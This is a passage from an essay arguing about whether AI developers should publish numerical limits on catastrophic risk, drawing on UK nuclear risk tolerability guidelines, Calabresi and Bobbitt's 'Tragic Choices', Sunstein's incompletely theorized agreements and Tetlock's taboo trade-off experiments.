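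A number would make some other mistakes easier to catch. If Anthropic had put the sabotage risk at 0.01% in February and 0.1% in August, readers could ask what evidence justified the tenfold increase, and could add up the risks from several reports. So the third developer, which publishes its reasons without a number, has made its choice harder to check, though it hasn't hidden it. This complaint is weaker than the fifth premise, but it's a reasonable ground for the sixth.

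### The British case for publishing

The inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station heard evidence from 1983 to 1985. Its inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, thought the public had too little information to understand how regulators judged nuclear safety. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk to workers and the public that it considered tolerable. HSE responded in 1988 with *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, which it revised in 1992 after receiving comments and after a second inquiry, into a proposed station at Hinkley Point.

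HSE proposed a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 per year on a worker's risk of death, and 1 in 10,000 per year for a member of the public. It explained that the workers' ceiling was close to the risk in the more dangerous ordinary industries, and that the public's was a tenth of the workers'. It also explained that people who tolerate a risk are trusting someone to control it properly.

Because HSE gave its reasons, critics could object to them. Anyone who shared Fischhoff and colleagues' doubts about using past decisions to guide new ones could point out that the most dangerous existing jobs may be too dangerous. Someone living near a reactor could ask why the public's limit was a tenth of the workers' and not a hundredth. If HSE had published only "1 in 10,000", critics could have disputed the number but not the reasoning behind it. If it had written only that risks must be "low", they would have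 had little to dispute.

This history supports the sixth premise without relying on the fifth. Layfield could ask for guidelines whether or not officials already had figures in mind, and writing, defending and revising them could improve the choice in either case. The history is weaker evidence about AI developers, because HSE was setting standards for an industry it regulated, whereas a developer that publishes a ceiling for itself can loosen it without an inspector holding an inquiry first. The British record shows that a public body can state numbers about deaths, give its reasons and continue operating, but it doesn't establish that publication made the power stations safer.

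### Tragic choices

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt explain why a society might prefer to be less explicit. They study decisions about scarce goods that people need to live, such as kidney dialysis in the 1960s. Someone has to decide how many machines to provide and which patients get them. Openly stating a rule for either decision offends a value the society holds, because a budget for machines puts a price on life and a ranking of patients implies that their lives are not of equal worth.

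In Seattle, a committee of local citizens chose which medically suitable patients would get dialysis, partly by judging what kind of people they were. Many people were appalled when they learned how it worked. In 1972 Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for almost everyone who needed it. That ended the committee's choice but left others like it, because the money could have saved people with other diseases. Calabresi and Bobbitt think societies often move from one method to another like this as people see the harm each one does.

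One of the methods they discuss is the jury, which represents the community and gives a verdict without reasons. Jurors in a criminal trial must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, and courts generally avoid turning this into a percentage. If courts stated a standard of 95%, they would be announcing that the law tolerates convicting some innocent people. Few people would call a verdict illegitimate because the court didn't state a number.

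An AI company might argue that its board, like a jury or the dialysis committee, should be free to reach a judgement without putting a number on human survival. But a jury doesn't have to give reasons because it has nothing to gain from the verdict, whereas the company's directors and executives may own shares in it. The dialysis committee also faced a shortage it had not created, and some patients would have died whatever it decided, while a developer can usually decline to release a model. The developer's position is closer to the committee's only if holding back is dangerous too, as Anthropic argued when it moved towards judging its risks against its competitors'.

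In *Tragic Choices*, Calabresi and Bobbitt describe evasion and disguise as ways a society protects its values, but they count the loss of honesty as a real harm. A developer that relied on this account to answer the argument would be admitting that it had obscured a choice and claiming that it was right to do so, which may be more than it wants to concede. This reply does not refute the fifth premise for anyone who does have a limit, but it gives a reason to reject the sixth.

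### Agreeing on a decision but not on a theory

Developers could draw a better defence from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges who disagree deeply about morality often agree on how to decide a case, because they can settle it on narrow grounds and leave the deeper questions alone. Sunstein thinks this is often a virtue, because it lets people who disagree live together, treats the losing side with some respect, and avoids committing a court to a grand theory that may be wrong.

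A board can decide in the same way. One of Cedar's directors might count future generations, another might care only about people alive today, and a third might object to imposing any serious risk on people who haven't consented. All three could vote to hold a model back, though each might have a different limit in mind, or one might refuse to think in terms of limits. No single limit would be hidden behind their decision, and it would be no less legitimate for that.

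But Sunstein's point applies just as well to numbers. Koessler and colleagues report the worry that setting a limit requires agreement on how much a life is worth, but Sunstein's work suggests that it may not. People agree on a speed limit of 70 miles per hour for different reasons, such as saving lives, saving fuel or avoiding an argument, without first settling the value of a life. Cedar's directors could adopt a ceiling of 0.1% in the same way, so a developer can't justify having no limit by saying that its directors disagree about ethics.

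His defence also works better for disagreements about values than for disagreements about facts. Kent's analysts had agreed on a sentence without agreeing on how likely the attack was, and an official deciding whether to send help to Yugoslavia needed to know that. A board can keep the peace by leaving moral theories unstated, but it deprives its directors of information if it doesn't state a fourfold disagreement about the danger.

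### Why people avoid saying the number

Decision-makers may also keep quiet about a trade-off because people punish those who are explicit about it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested this in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). They call a trade-off taboo when it sets something people hold sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money, and tragic when both sides are sacred. In their first experiment, paying someone to clean a house bothered few participants, but buying and selling human organs, votes or the right to adopt orphans provoked moral outrage.

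In the second experiment, each participant read one version of a story about a hospital administrator named Robert and then judged him. In the taboo version, Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on other hospital needs. In the tragic version, he had one liver and could save either Johnny or another boy who was just as ill. The researchers also varied which option Robert chose and whether he found the decision easy or agonised over it.

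People thought better of Robert if he took a long time to decide in the tragic version, but worse of him if he did so in the taboo version, even when he chose to save Johnny. Merely considering whether the money might be worth more than the boy counted against him. People who had read about taboo trade-offs also became more eager to reaffirm the values those trade-offs violated, which the researchers call moral cleansing.

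If an AI executive announces that her company accepts a 0.1% chance of killing everyone in return for a profitable product, she is explicitly trading human life against money. Even if she calculates the risk carefully and then cancels the release, some people may condemn her for having done the calculation. The experiment suggests she would do better to say nothing, or to describe a tragic trade-off between risking lives and curing diseases. Developers may well believe what they say about cures, but the experiment gives them a reason to say it even if they don't.

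The participants were reacting to short stories about a named child, and the public may respond differently to a small probability spread over billions of people. HSE published its figures without a disastrous reaction, though it did not profit from the power stations. Even if the public reacted as strongly as the participants did, that would explain why a developer avoids stating the number, but it would not show that the developer is right to. The trade-off exists either way, as it does for Robert, whose hospital has only $1 million to spend whether or not he admits to thinking about it.

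The outrage isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Some people who object to the 0.1% figure may think no company is entitled to make this trade on any terms, and a published number would help them argue that. They therefore have a reason to support disclosure, even though they would hate the number.

Outrage also gives companies a reason to become like Birch. An executive who expects a leaked memo or a lawsuit may decide it's safer never to ask the analysts for an estimate, so that there is none to find. A rule that punished companies only for concealing their limits would reward her for this. If a regulator set the ceiling, as Campos and colleagues would prefer, she could ask for the estimate without having to defend the limit as her own choice.
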